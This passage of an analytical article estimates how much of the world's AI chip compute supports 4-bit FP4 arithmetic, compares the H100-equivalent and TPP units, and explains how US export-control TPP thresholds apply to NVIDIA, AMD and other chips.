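Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period. Rounding could explain the difference between the Hopper figures. The model puts Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which Huang may have rounded to $100 billion, and implies a price per chip closer to $30,000 than $25,000.

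Rounding doesn't explain the 15% Blackwell gap, since 2.54 million GPUs would be about 5 million dies, and the head of a listed company is more likely to round sales down than up. Epoch AI suggests it may have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, overestimated Blackwell's price, or missed sales of cheaper versions such as the B100. The first two errors would make any 4-bit share based on the model too low. Correcting the third would raise the unit count but lower the average speed per chip.

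### The share of NVIDIA's stock in October 2025

The model splits the 2.54 million Blackwells into 1.6 million B200s and 0.94 million B300s. Epoch AI uses the ratings of the GB versions because most buyers choose those, and the sums below do too. TPP, the export-control measure, is operations per second multiplied by bit length, calculated for whichever format gives the highest result.

| | H100 and H200 | B200 | B300 | Total | 4-bit share |
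|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units (millions) | 4.3 | 1.6 | 0.94 | 6.84 | 37% |
| FP8 rate (10^21 operations per second) | 8.5 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 21.2 | 60% |
| TPP (billions) | 68.1 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 188.5 | 64% |
| Fastest format (10^21 operations per second) | 8.5 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 38.6 | 78% |

In each row, the 4-bit share is the sum of the B200 and B300 figures divided by the total. For FP8, that is 12.7 ÷ 21.2. The last row uses FP8 ratings for Hopper chips and FP4 ratings for Blackwell chips.

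The share more than doubles from the first row to the last, although every row uses the same hardware and sales. Uncertainty in the chip counts changes the share less. Epoch AI's 90% interval for H100 and H200 sales in a typical 2024 quarter extends about 15% either side of the median. If the Hopper count were 15% too high and the Blackwell count 15% too low, the 4-bit share would be 44% by units and 67% by FP8 rate. If the errors were reversed, it would be 30% and 52%. Errors in opposite directions are realistic because revenue wrongly credited to one generation is missing from the other.

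Huang's round figures of 4 million and 3 million, with Blackwell split between B200 and B300 in the same proportion, give shares of 43%, 65%, 69% and 82%. Using HGX ratings instead of GB ratings has a smaller effect, lowering the FP8 share from 60% to 57%.

The example also leaves out older chips and those made for China. NVIDIA sold about 1.0 million A100s and A800s (the A800 was a version for China), 0.1 million H800s and nearly 1 million H20s from 2022 to 2024, by Epoch AI's count. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from a US think tank, adds 460,000 H20s for 2025. None of these chips supports FP4. The share by units depends heavily on how many weak chips are counted. Including all of these chips cuts it from 37% to 27%, but cuts the share by 8-bit rate only from 60% to 56%, because an H20 has just 15% of an H100's 8-bit rate.

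IFP made its own estimate of the stock at the end of 2025:

| Chips | Units (millions) | Assumed FP8 rate (trillion operations per second) | Total (10^21 operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 and H800 | 3.56 | 1,979 | 7.05 |
| H20 | 1.46 | 296 | 0.43 |
| Blackwell | 3.1 | 4,500 | 13.95 |

Blackwell therefore made up 65% of the two generations' installed FP8 compute. Extending Epoch's model to December gives 64% for the same mix of chips. The estimates agree partly by luck, because they differ in two ways that push the share in opposite directions. IFP assumes that NVIDIA made only 160,000 H100s and H200s in 2025, whereas Epoch's figures imply about 700,000 by October. IFP also counts fewer Blackwells at the end of December than Epoch's extended model does, and barely more than Huang claimed two months earlier.

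### Adding the other makers

At the end of 2025, AMD was the only large maker besides Nvidia shipping chips in volume that multiplied FP4 faster than 8-bit formats. Sales by Google, Amazon and Huawei add to total compute but not to the FP4 part, so an analyst needs only a reasonable estimate of those three makers' compute.

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. Broadcom had AI chip revenue of about $20 billion in 2025, and executives' comments suggest that custom processors accounted for around 65% of it, or $13 billion. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google. To estimate the price of each chip, it adds up the cost of the parts and assumes that Broadcom keeps about 60% of the selling price as gross profit, so a TPU v7 that costs roughly $5,000 to make sells for about $12,000. Another research firm put the price at $8,000. At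 that price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips, and because none of them support FP4, the 4-bit share of the market would be lower.

Amazon designs Trainium chips for its own data centres, so there is no chip revenue from which to estimate shipments. Estimates for Trainium2 started from satellite images of two large sites and guesses about what share of all Trainium chips they held. In late January 2026, Epoch AI was still "relatively confident", according to a note in its table, that shipments had passed 2 million. About a week later, Amazon said it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI's earlier central estimate of 2.5 million was 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Correcting this error raises the 4-bit share of world compute by only about one and a half percentage points.

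AMD's output needs more care to estimate, because its MI350 series has fast FP4 and its earlier chips don't. The company combines AI chips with ordinary server processors in its data-centre revenue, but it disclosed that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI extrapolates from that figure, estimating that AI chips made up 25% to 40% of the division's revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and 40% to 53% in the third, when the MI350 series arrived. An MI300X cost $10,000 to $15,000 and an MI355X $25,000 to $30,000, so an error in the assumed mix of models changes both the estimated number of chips and the share counted as 4-bit.

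For Huawei, Epoch AI compares outside estimates of chip volume instead of using revenue, and those estimates differ widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of the newer Ascend 910C, Bernstein projected 350,000, and the US Commerce Department said Huawei would make only 200,000 Ascend chips of all kinds. Epoch chose 600,000 of the 910C and 200,000 of the older 910B. Its totals for 2024 and 2025 together come to about 710,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same combined 8-bit rate. Even if the true figure were half that, the world's 4-bit share would change by less than one percentage point, though an estimate for China alone would change a great deal.

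### New output, chips sold and chips running

"Share of output" can refer to the chips sold in one quarter or to everything sold so far. In a fast-growing market the two are far apart. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of the largest sellers, gives new compute for the last quarter of 2025:

| Maker | New compute (thousand H100e) | Of which on chips with fast FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 2,960 | about 2,880 |
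| Google | 976 | none |
| AMD | 226 | most |
| Amazon | 221 | none |
| Huawei | 132 | none |
| Total | 4,515 | about 3,060 |

The chart doesn't divide sales by format, so the last column is an estimate. It subtracts about 80,000 Hoppers from NVIDIA's total, the number that would bring in $2 billion of revenue, and assumes that the MI350 series made up most of AMD's total. On these assumptions, chips that support 4-bit formats provided about 68% of new 8-bit compute. That share would be 69% if all of AMD's chips were counted as supporting them, and 64% if none were.

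Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total of AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e. The 2.54 million Blackwells sold by October equal 6.4 million H100e. Blackwell sales in November and December add about 1.9 million H100e, and AMD's MI350 series adds perhaps 0.3 million, for a total of 8.6 million. Counting the same makers' products, the 4-bit share is therefore 68% for the latest quarter and 43% for all chips sold by the end of 2025.

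Some of the chips sold are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, assuming installation takes one quarter. This excludes the final quarter's sales, and those newest chips are more likely to support FP4. Of the 16 million H100e that remain, chips with FP4 supply about 5.6 million, or 35%.

According to Epoch AI, a chip's logic dies are finished roughly 16 weeks before the product ships and packaged about 8 weeks before. When Blackwell made up a third of NVIDIA's sales in the winter of 2024–25, factories were already making dies for the spring, when its share would reach nearly 70%. Production estimates based on sales should therefore use the following quarter's sales. Sales also leave out the unsold stock that NVIDIA and AMD hold. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese maker, is unusual in publishing both production and sales figures. It produced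 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436.

### Bringing the estimate up to late 2026

Extending the NVIDIA example by a year requires four more quarters of revenue. NVIDIA reported $68.1 billion for the quarter to January 2026, $96.2 billion for the quarter to July and $115.8 billion for the quarter to October. Interpolation gives about $81 billion for the quarter to April, which brings the total to about $361 billion. If data centres brought in 92% of that and computing made up 82% of data-centre revenue, NVIDIA earned about $272 billion from AI computing.

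Rubin accounts for a small part of the computing revenue. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports Rubin's first large quarter of sales. Without Rubin, computing revenue is about $256 billion, equivalent to 5.9 million GB300s at the middle of the 2025 price range. If a Rubin GPU costs twice as much as a GB300, Rubin's revenue is equivalent to about 0.2 million GPUs. That price is an assumption, but any plausible alternative would change the shares below by at most one percentage point.

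Revenue in the first of those quarters implies about 1.2 million Blackwells, or 3.0 million H100e, which is close to the 2.96 million that Voronoi's chart shows for NVIDIA over a period that started a month earlier.

| 4-bit share of NVIDIA's H100-and-later stock | October 2025, modelled sales | October 2025, Huang's figures | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By units | 37% | 43% | 67% |
| By FP8 rate | 60% | 65% | 84% |
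| By TPP | 64% | 69% | 88% |
| By fastest format | 78% | 82% | 94% |

The 2026 column assumes that every Blackwell sold after October 2025 was a B300 and that Hopper sales were negligible. The B300 already made up two-thirds of Blackwell revenue in the quarter ending October 2025, so the first assumption overstates the B300's share a little. That assumption affects only the last two rows.

The trends in Epoch AI's *AI chips* are enough for a rough estimate of the 4-bit share across the whole market. The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales rose from 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 to 9.0 million in the third quarter of 2026. Google's TPUs supplied 2 million of the 9.0 million. If Amazon and Huawei grew in line with the market, they supplied about 0.7 million more. The remaining 6.3 million came from NVIDIA and AMD, so the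 4-bit share of new output was about 70%.

Adding three quarters of sales to the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 gives a world stock of about 42 million by the end of September 2026. That is 2.7 times the total a year earlier, close to the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit compute that Epoch AI reports. At 68% of new sales, chips with FP4 made up about 23.4 million H100e of that stock, or 56%. They probably passed half around mid-2026.

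How Google's newest chips are classified could change these figures substantially. Epoch AI counts roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter and attributes part of the growth in their compute to a shift towards more powerful chips. On average, each was worth 2.5 H100e, slightly more than a TPU v7, which suggests that some were a later model. If half of Google's compute that quarter came from chips with fast FP4, the 4-bit share of new output would be 81% instead of 70%. Identifying the formats this later model supports would improve the estimate more than refining NVIDIA chip prices.

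### When a chip's ratings conflict

So far the uncertainty has been about how many chips were sold. For some Chinese chips the speed is in doubt as well. Cambricon's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, has three published ratings, which Epoch AI lists together:

| Published figure | Implied 8-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | H100e per chip | 110,000 chips sold in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 trillion INT8 operations per second | 512 | 0.26 | 28,500 H100e |
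| TPP of 4,493 | 562 | 0.28 | 31,300 H100e |
| 345 trillion FP16 operations per second | 690 | 0.35 | 38,400 H100e |

The conversions in the second and third rows are guesses. The second row divides TPP by 8 bits, and the third assumes that the chip runs INT8 at twice its FP16 rate.

The figures can't all be right. TPP is the highest product of speed and bit length across formats, so no format's product can exceed it, but the FP16 figure gives 345 × 16 = 5,520, well above the TPP figure of 4,493. Press reports that the chip delivers about 80% of an A100's performance don't resolve the conflict. They match the INT8 figure, which is 82% of the A100's, but not the FP16 figure, which is 111%. Epoch AI uses the INT8 rating and treats the result as uncertain.

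Cambricon's estimated compute for 2025 therefore varies by 35% depending on the source used, even before accounting for uncertainty about sales. The difference is negligible in a world total of 20 million H100e. It would matter more in a comparison of Chinese makers, especially if the company reaches its reported 2026 target of 500,000 chips. None of the three ratings is for a 4-bit format, so the chip belongs with those lacking FP4 unless a data sheet shows otherwise.

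When a chip's speed rating is uncertain, an analyst should carry the whole range through the calculation. Epoch AI does this for Huawei's chips by simulation. It repeatedly draws a speed for the 910B from between 280 and 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a number of units from another range. The resulting estimate for 2025 is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

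### Projecting the share

Published forecasts usually give sales by chip generation, so readers have to derive the share by format. IFP gives that share directly in its comparison of American and Chinese production for 2026. It treats all of NVIDIA's output, which it estimates at 63% of the US total, as capable of FP4, and adds 7% for Google, for a total of 70%.

The 7% follows a different rule from the one used here. IFP estimates that TPUs make up 13% of US production, notes that they support INT4, which is useful for inference but not training, and counts about half of them. This multiplies a hardware count by a guess about how Google uses the chips. IFP also leaves out AMD as too small to matter. A strict FP4 count would start from 63% and add AMD, so IFP's total matches the 70% derived above for the third quarter of 2026 only by coincidence.

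To project the share of the installed stock, an analyst needs five quantities:

future share = (F + f × N) ÷ (T + N − R)

F is the compute of the FP4 chips already sold, T is the total compute sold so far, N is the new compute expected over the period, f is the FP4 part of that new compute, and R is the compute retired. The formula assumes that only chips without FP4 retire, which is reasonable for the next few years because those chips are the oldest.

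From September 2026 to the end of 2027, growth of 2.5-fold a year would add about 94 million H100e to the existing 42 million. The result depends mainly on f:

| FP4 part of new compute | 4-bit share of stock, end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 59% |
| 68% | 64% |
| 85% | 76% |

Slower growth would barely change the estimate. If annual output doubled instead of growing 2.5-fold, the middle row would still be 64%. Retiring old chips has little effect on the share by compute, since they are slow and few by current standards. The chips in Epoch's table sold before 2024 total only 1.6 million H100e, and scrapping all of them would raise the middle row by less than one percentage point. Retiring all chips without FP4 sold before 2025, roughly 6 million H100e, would raise it by three points. Retirements have a larger effect on the share by units. If owners had scrapped the 0.9 million H100s sold before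 2024, the share by units in NVIDIA's October 2026 stock would be 72% instead of 67%.

If f stays constant, the share of the stock gradually approaches f and can't pass it except through retirements. NVIDIA's shift from Blackwell to Rubin does not by itself raise f, because both generations have FP4, but Rubin does add more compute per chip. NVIDIA's forecasts often group the two together. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* quotes NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, who spoke in November 2025 of "half a trillion dollars in Blackwell and Rubin revenue" from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026. That forecast covers only chips with FP4. If 82% of the money pays for computing and every chip costs as much as a GB300, the forecast corresponds to about 9.5 million GPUs.

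Future changes in f will come mostly from the rest of the market. Huawei's Ascend 950PR and AMD's MI455X would raise it as they replace older models. Faster growth at Google would lower it if the added TPUs lack fast FP4. Amazon's Trainium3 would raise it only under the looser native test.

Sales to China could revive shipments of Hopper chips, which don't support FP4. IFP notes that in December 2025 the Commerce Department was reportedly allowing exports of the H200. NVIDIA's forecast of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, so a projection based on it excludes those sales. If NVIDIA sold 1 million H200s there, they would add 1 million H100e to N but nothing to its FP4 part. In a stock of 136 million H100e, that would lower the FP4 share by about half a percentage point.

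## Choosing a unit: operations per second, H100-equivalents or TPP

In October 2025, the 4-bit share of NVIDIA's stock was 60% measured by FP8 rate and 78% measured by each chip's fastest format, with the same chips and sales in both cases. Analysts mostly choose among four units of compute. In the formulas below, n is the number of chips of one model, and the sum runs over all models.

| Unit | Formula | Assumption behind it |
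|---|---|---|
| Operations per second in one fixed format | sum of n × dense rate in that format | Every chip supports the format and its owner would use it |
| Operations per second in each chip's fastest format | sum of n × highest dense rate | An operation is worth the same at any precision |
| H100e | sum of n × dense 8-bit rate ÷ 1,979 trillion | 8-bit arithmetic is a fair stand-in for the work |
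| TPP | sum of n × highest value of (dense rate in trillions × bits) | An operation's worth is proportional to its bit length |

Here is what each unit makes of six chips, as multiples of the H100, with GB ratings for Blackwell:

| Chip | BF16 rate | H100e | TPP | Fastest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| H200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
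| GB200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 17.7 |

An analyst could switch between BF16 operations per second, H100e and TPP without changing any comparison among chips up to and including the GB200. The choice of unit does affect comparisons that include the GB300 or Rubin, which make up most of what NVIDIA now sells.

### One fixed format

A total in a single format is the easiest to check, because each rate comes straight from a data sheet. But it is misleading when some of the chips lack the format. An FP4 total counts every Hopper chip as zero, and an FP8 total does the same for the A100. It is also misleading when makers scale back support for a format, as NVIDIA has done with INT8.

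A fixed format does suit questions about progress over time, since it holds the type of work constant. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, fitted exponential trends to the peak ratings of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Without sparsity, the rates grew as follows:

| Format | Growth per year | Doubling time |
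|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 62% | 1.43 years |
| FP32 | 51% | 1.67 years |
| FP64, chips with many FP64 units | 40% | 2.05 years |
| FP64, chips with few FP64 units | 20% | 3.79 years |

The FP16 trend also includes a change of format. NVIDIA's GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so the researchers used FP32 rates for the older chips, the speed at which those chips could do 16-bit work. FP16 circuits and then tensor cores raised the rate roughly tenfold within a few years. In FP64, by contrast, NVIDIA's fastest chip is still the H100 from 2022, and its successors have been slower.

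The sample of devices affects the estimated growth rate about as much as the number format does. Epoch AI had estimated 16-bit growth at 36% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues say their estimate differs because Epoch covered a wider range of devices, about 170 from several makers, and analysed tensor-core rates separately from ordinary ones.

The paper leaves FP8 and FP4 out of its trends on the grounds that halving the bits usually doubles the rate, so a reader can extrapolate from FP16. A footnote names the B300 as an exception, which matters later in the paper.

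### Each chip's fastest format

Chipmakers tend to advertise speeds in the fastest format. The best-known example is "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive. In the 2024 version of the law, NVIDIA claimed a thousandfold gain in AI compute over eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second in FP16 on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion in sparse FP4 on Blackwell.

Removing sparsity halves the 20,000 figure to 10,000, and moving from FP4 back to 16 bits reduces it to 2,500. The like-for-like gain is therefore about 132-fold, and the remaining factor of eight comes from sparsity and lower precision. Annual growth is then about 84% rather than 138%.

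Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such a trend is no use for forecasting, because bit widths can't keep shrinking. NVIDIA has already halved them twice, from 16 bits to 4, and only two more halvings are possible before a number has a single bit. A customer who has moved a workload from FP16 to FP4 does get the extra speed. But a fleet total in this unit is an upper bound, because it counts every chip that supports FP4 as if its owner had made that move.

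### H100-equivalents

Epoch AI prefers H100e because people can picture a number of chips more easily than 10^21 operations per second. It chose the H100 as the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It uses 8-bit performance because it understands 8-bit formats to be in wide use for inference, and for training at the major labs. It accepts either FP8 or INT8, so it can calculate H100e for the A100 and Huawei's chips from their INT8 performance.

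Epoch concedes that using another bit width, or TPP, can give different ratios between chips, but argues that the choice doesn't matter in most cases because peak rates usually scale inversely with bit width. The argument holds when both chips scale this way. If a chip's rate at b bits is k ÷ b and the H100's is K ÷ b, their ratio is k ÷ K for any b.

The B300 breaks that pattern, because only its FP4 rate is higher than the B200's. In H100e the two chips are identical, so a data centre that replaced every B200 with a B300 would show no gain. That is correct if the owner runs FP8, but it misses the increase in throughput if the owner runs FP4.

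Rubin departs from the pattern in the other direction, with an FP8 rate 4.4 times its BF16 rate. It is therefore equivalent to 8.8 H100s in 8-bit work and 4.0 in 16-bit work. Amazon's Trainium3 has a similar but smaller gap, at roughly 1.3 H100s in 8 bits and 0.7 in BF16.

How much this matters depends on how many of these chips are in the total. By the estimates in the previous section, NVIDIA's stock of H100 and later chips in October 2025 came to 10.7 million H100e. Dividing the stock's total TPP by that of one H100 gives 11.9 million, or 11% more. For October 2026 the figures are 27.4 million and 36.0 million, a difference of almost a third, because most of the chips sold in between were B300s. Epoch's argument was good enough when it built the database, but it gets weaker with every quarter of B300 sales. Anyone quoting a recent total in H100e should say that it doesn't account for FP4.

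H100e also leaves out memory, as do the other three units, so the H100 and H200 count the same in all of them. But the H200 has about 40% more memory bandwidth, and IFP cites NVIDIA's figure of up to twice the H100's inference performance on large language models. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth grew by about 23% a year, against 62% for FP16 operations, so operation counts are becoming a worse measure of performance on tasks limited by memory.

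### How the export rules define TPP

TPP comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The agency uses it to decide which chips need a licence. The current definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

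MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (D = A × B + C) per second, in trillions. In practice, 2 × MacTOPS is the rate on the data sheet, and TPP is that rate times the number of bits.

In the TPP formula, the bit length is that of the widest input to the multiplication. The rate is the highest that the maker claims in its manual or brochure, but for chips that handle both sparse and dense matrices, only the dense rate counts. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs are added together. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts.

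For NVIDIA's recent chips, with GB ratings for Blackwell, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | none | 15,832 |
| B200 | 2,500 × 16 = 40,000 | 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 | 10,000 × 4 = 40,000 | 40,000 |
| B300 | 2,500 × 16 = 40,000 | 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 | 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 4,000 × 16 = 64,000 | 17,500 × 8 = 140,000 | 35,000 × 4 = 140,000 | 140,000 |

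On HGX boards, the B200 has a TPP of 36,000 and the B300 has a TPP of 54,000. The B200's rate doubles each time the bit length halves, so its TPP doesn't depend on the format, which is how the formula is meant to work. The B300's TPP does vary by format, and the 54,000 is its FP4 value because the rule uses the highest one.

The widest-input clause covers the mixed arithmetic that many 4-bit models need. Suppose a chip multiplies 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations at 5,000 trillion operations per second. The rule uses the wider input, so the TPP is 5,000 × 8 = 40,000. Counting the weights' 4 bits would give 20,000, and a maker could halve a chip's score by narrowing one input. If the chip first converts the weights to BF16, the operation counts as 16-bit because the chip is multiplying 16-bit numbers. The width of the running total doesn't matter, so multiplying FP4 values still counts as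 4-bit even if the chip adds up the products in FP32.

### The thresholds, converted into rates

Because TPP is a rate times a bit length, every threshold corresponds to a different speed in each format:

| TPP threshold | 16-bit rate | 8-bit rate | 4-bit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 2,400 | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| 4,800 | 300 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 21,000 | 1,312.5 | 2,625 | 5,250 |

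Rates are in trillions of dense operations per second. A chip reaches the threshold if it reaches any one of the three.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled class, which narrowly includes the A100, at 4,992. The lower thresholds also depend on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into the most tightly controlled class if its density is at least 5.92. A second, less restricted class covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Without a density test, a maker could avoid the 4,800 threshold by selling several small chips in place of one large one.

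NVIDIA designed the H20 to fall below the export-control thresholds. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under 2,400. A chip with that TPP needs at least 740 square millimetres of logic die to also stay below a density of 3.2, so NVIDIA had to use a large die and limit its speed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, introduced the 21,000 threshold. Until then, the agency presumed that it would deny licences for such chips to China and Macau. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and other listed conditions are met. The agency gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD's closely related MI300X has a TPP of about 2,600 × 8 = 20,800, just under the threshold. The B200 far exceeds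 it in every format.

For a chip in between, the choice of format could decide whether it meets the limits. IFP says the B30A, a Blackwell chip that NVIDIA proposed for China, has roughly half the performance of a B300. Half of a B300's TPP is 27,000 to 30,000, depending on the version, which is over the TPP limit. Counting only FP8, it would be 18,000 to 20,000, which is under. If NVIDIA had also halved the B300's memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second, only the FP4 rate would have kept the B30A from meeting both limits. The question is hypothetical, since President Trump had already refused to allow the chip and the January policy covers only products on sale in the United States when the policy came out.

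The same rule also uses TPP to limit export volume. The aggregate TPP of a chip's exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the aggregate TPP of that chip shipped to customers in the United States. The choice of unit makes no difference here because both totals cover the same chip, so its TPP cancels and the cap is one chip exported for every two shipped to US customers.

The latest change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came into force on 19 November 2026. It extends licensing to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12 million, in one data centre or across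 several linked ones. None of the changes the firm lists affects the TPP formula or the 4,800 TPP threshold.

Twelve million TPP sounds like a lot, but it is a small cluster by current standards:

| Chip | Number that reaches 12 million TPP |
|---|---|
| H20 | about 5,070 |
| H200 | about 760 |
| GB200 | 300 |
| GB300 | 200 |
| Rubin | about 86 |

A cloud company therefore reaches the limit with a third fewer GB300s than GB200s, even if its customers never use FP4. Without FP4, 200 GB300s would do no more work than 200 GB200s, which count as only 8 million TPP.

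### A published gap that depends on FP4

Del Sozzo and colleagues used TPP to estimate how far export controls hold back the countries they target. They divided the TPP of the best NVIDIA chip available in the United States, the B300, by that of the best chip NVIDIA could export. Under the 2025 rules, the best exportable chip was the H20, and the ratio was 23.6. The ratio fell to 3.54 after the US government agreed in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to approved customers.

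Both figures depend on the B300's FP4 rate. The footnote on the B300 gives 14,000 trillion operations per second for FP4 and 4,500 for FP8. Multiplying 14,000 by 4 gives a TPP of 56,000, and dividing by 2,368 and 15,832 reproduces the published gaps. The 14,000 looks like NVIDIA's 13,500 rounded up, which adds a little. Using FP8 takes away much more:

| Best exportable chip | As published | With FP4 at 13,500 | With FP8 at 4,500 |
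|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| H200 | 3.54 | 3.41 | 2.27 |

BF16 gives the same gaps as FP8. The researchers applied the legal definition correctly and label the gap as one in TPP. But the abstract calls it a "performance gap", which a reader would naturally take to mean that an American lab's chips are 3.54 times as fast as the H200. For a lab that trains in FP8, they are 2.27 times as fast. The paper leaves FP4 out of its growth rates because FP4 normally follows FP16, but its best-known comparison uses the one chip for which FP4 doesn't follow FP16.

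The policy change shrinks the gap by a factor of 6.7, whichever format is used. The B300 appears in both the old and new gaps, so it cancels out when they are compared, leaving the ratio of the H200 to the H20.

The study's figures for TPP per dollar need the same correction. They give the B300 5.16 times the TPP per dollar of the H20 and 2.57 times that of the H200. In FP8, these ratios fall to about 3.3 and 1.65. Using cloud rental prices and allowing for networking and energy, IFP estimated that H200 clusters deliver about 70% as much FP8 training compute per dollar as B300 clusters. That puts the B300's advantage over the H200 at about 1.4 times, much closer to the corrected 1.65 than to 2.57.

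The gap has also grown since the paper came out. NVIDIA is now shipping Rubin, while the H200 remains its fastest chip under the 21,000 line. Rubin's TPP is 8.8 times the H200's in either FP4 or FP8, and 4.0 times in BF16.

### Is it fair to weight operations by their bits?

IFP argues that TPP can mislead when used to compare chips of different generations, such as Hopper and Blackwell, because it treats FP4 and FP8 operations as directly comparable once they are multiplied by their bit widths. For many AI workloads they aren't comparable, since a developer whose model needs FP8 gains nothing from faster FP4 operations. IFP had used TPP in an earlier report on Blackwell exports, but its report on Hopper chips gave a range instead, bounded by the FP8 and FP4 figures.

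The objection is right about the B300 but not about every Blackwell chip. The B200's ratio to the H200 is about 2.5 in both FP8 and TPP, so using TPP doesn't raise the ratio to reflect the B200's FP4 support. Only the B300's ratio changes, from 2.5 in FP8 to 3.8 in TPP.

A GB300 would justify its TPP ratio of 3.8 if it performed half of its operations in FP8, at 5,000 trillion per second, and half in FP4, at 15,000 trillion per second. Each trillion operations would then take 0.5 ÷ 5,000 + 0.5 ÷ 15,000 seconds, for an average rate of 7,500 trillion per second, which is 3.8 times the H200's FP8 rate. TPP therefore values a GB300 as if half of its operations ran in FP4, but a GB200 or a Rubin GPU as if none did. No analyst would choose those assumptions on purpose, which seems a better reason than IFP's for keeping TPP out of estimates of useful compute.

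The case for TPP is that it was written as a legal test, and chipmakers have a strong incentive to design around such tests. The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its connections to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept nearly all of the original arithmetic speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) then rewrote the criteria, partly to simplify the calculations, and the new rule covered both chips. To sell the H20, NVIDIA had to cut the chip's arithmetic speed to about 15% of the H100's.

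The individual clauses of the TPP definition block easier ways to avoid the thresholds. If the rule used only INT8, the B300's TPP would be about 165 × 8 = 1,320, below every threshold, and NVIDIA's flagship would be uncontrolled. A rule based on BF16 would miss more than half of Rubin's TPP. Without bit weighting, the rule would set one limit for all operations and penalise a chip for offering short formats even if it moved no more data. Because TPP takes the highest weighted value, a chipmaker has to slow down every format to get below a threshold. Because it counts the widest input, the chipmaker can't relabel 8-bit work as 4-bit. The January 2026 rule also requires a US testing lab to confirm the specifications before export, so understating them in a brochure is not enough.

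TPP still ignores memory and excludes sparsity. IFP notes that the H20, despite its reduced arithmetic performance, offers highly competitive price-performance on some inference workloads. The January rule addresses the memory problem for licence reviews by limiting memory bandwidth. Sparse ratings are more meaningful on Rubin than on earlier chips, and Rubin's sparse FP4 rating of 50,000 would give it a TPP of 200,000 instead of 140,000. A chipmaker could therefore seek more speed under a fixed TPP limit by improving sparse performance.

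H100e is the better base for counting compute, because its one assumption about format is visible and the same for every chip. Resistance to gaming matters little for this purpose, since chipmakers don't redesign chips to lower an analyst's total. An H100e total should come with a second figure that uses the FP4 rate for chips that have one, to show how much the total could change if workloads move to 4 bits. TPP is the right unit for deciding whether a chip or a data centre needs a licence.

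## How much training uses 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic

H100e uses 8-bit arithmetic as a reasonable proxy for the work chips do. In training, developers now use formats ranging from 16-bit to 4-bit, often within a single run. Before using a chip's 4-bit rate to estimate a run's compute, an analyst has to know which matrix multiplications ran in 4 bits, what formats the others used, and how much time the chips spent converting numbers between formats.

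Each linear layer needs three matrix multiplications in training. The forward pass multiplies activations by weights. The backward pass multiplies gradients by weights to get the gradients for the previous layer, and gradients by activations to get the gradients for the layer's own weights. A chip reaches its FP4 rate only when both inputs are in FP4, so multiplying 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations doesn't run at that rate. Attention, normalisation and weight updates mostly run in wider formats, so faster FP4 circuits don't speed them up.

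### An NVFP4 recipe, step by step

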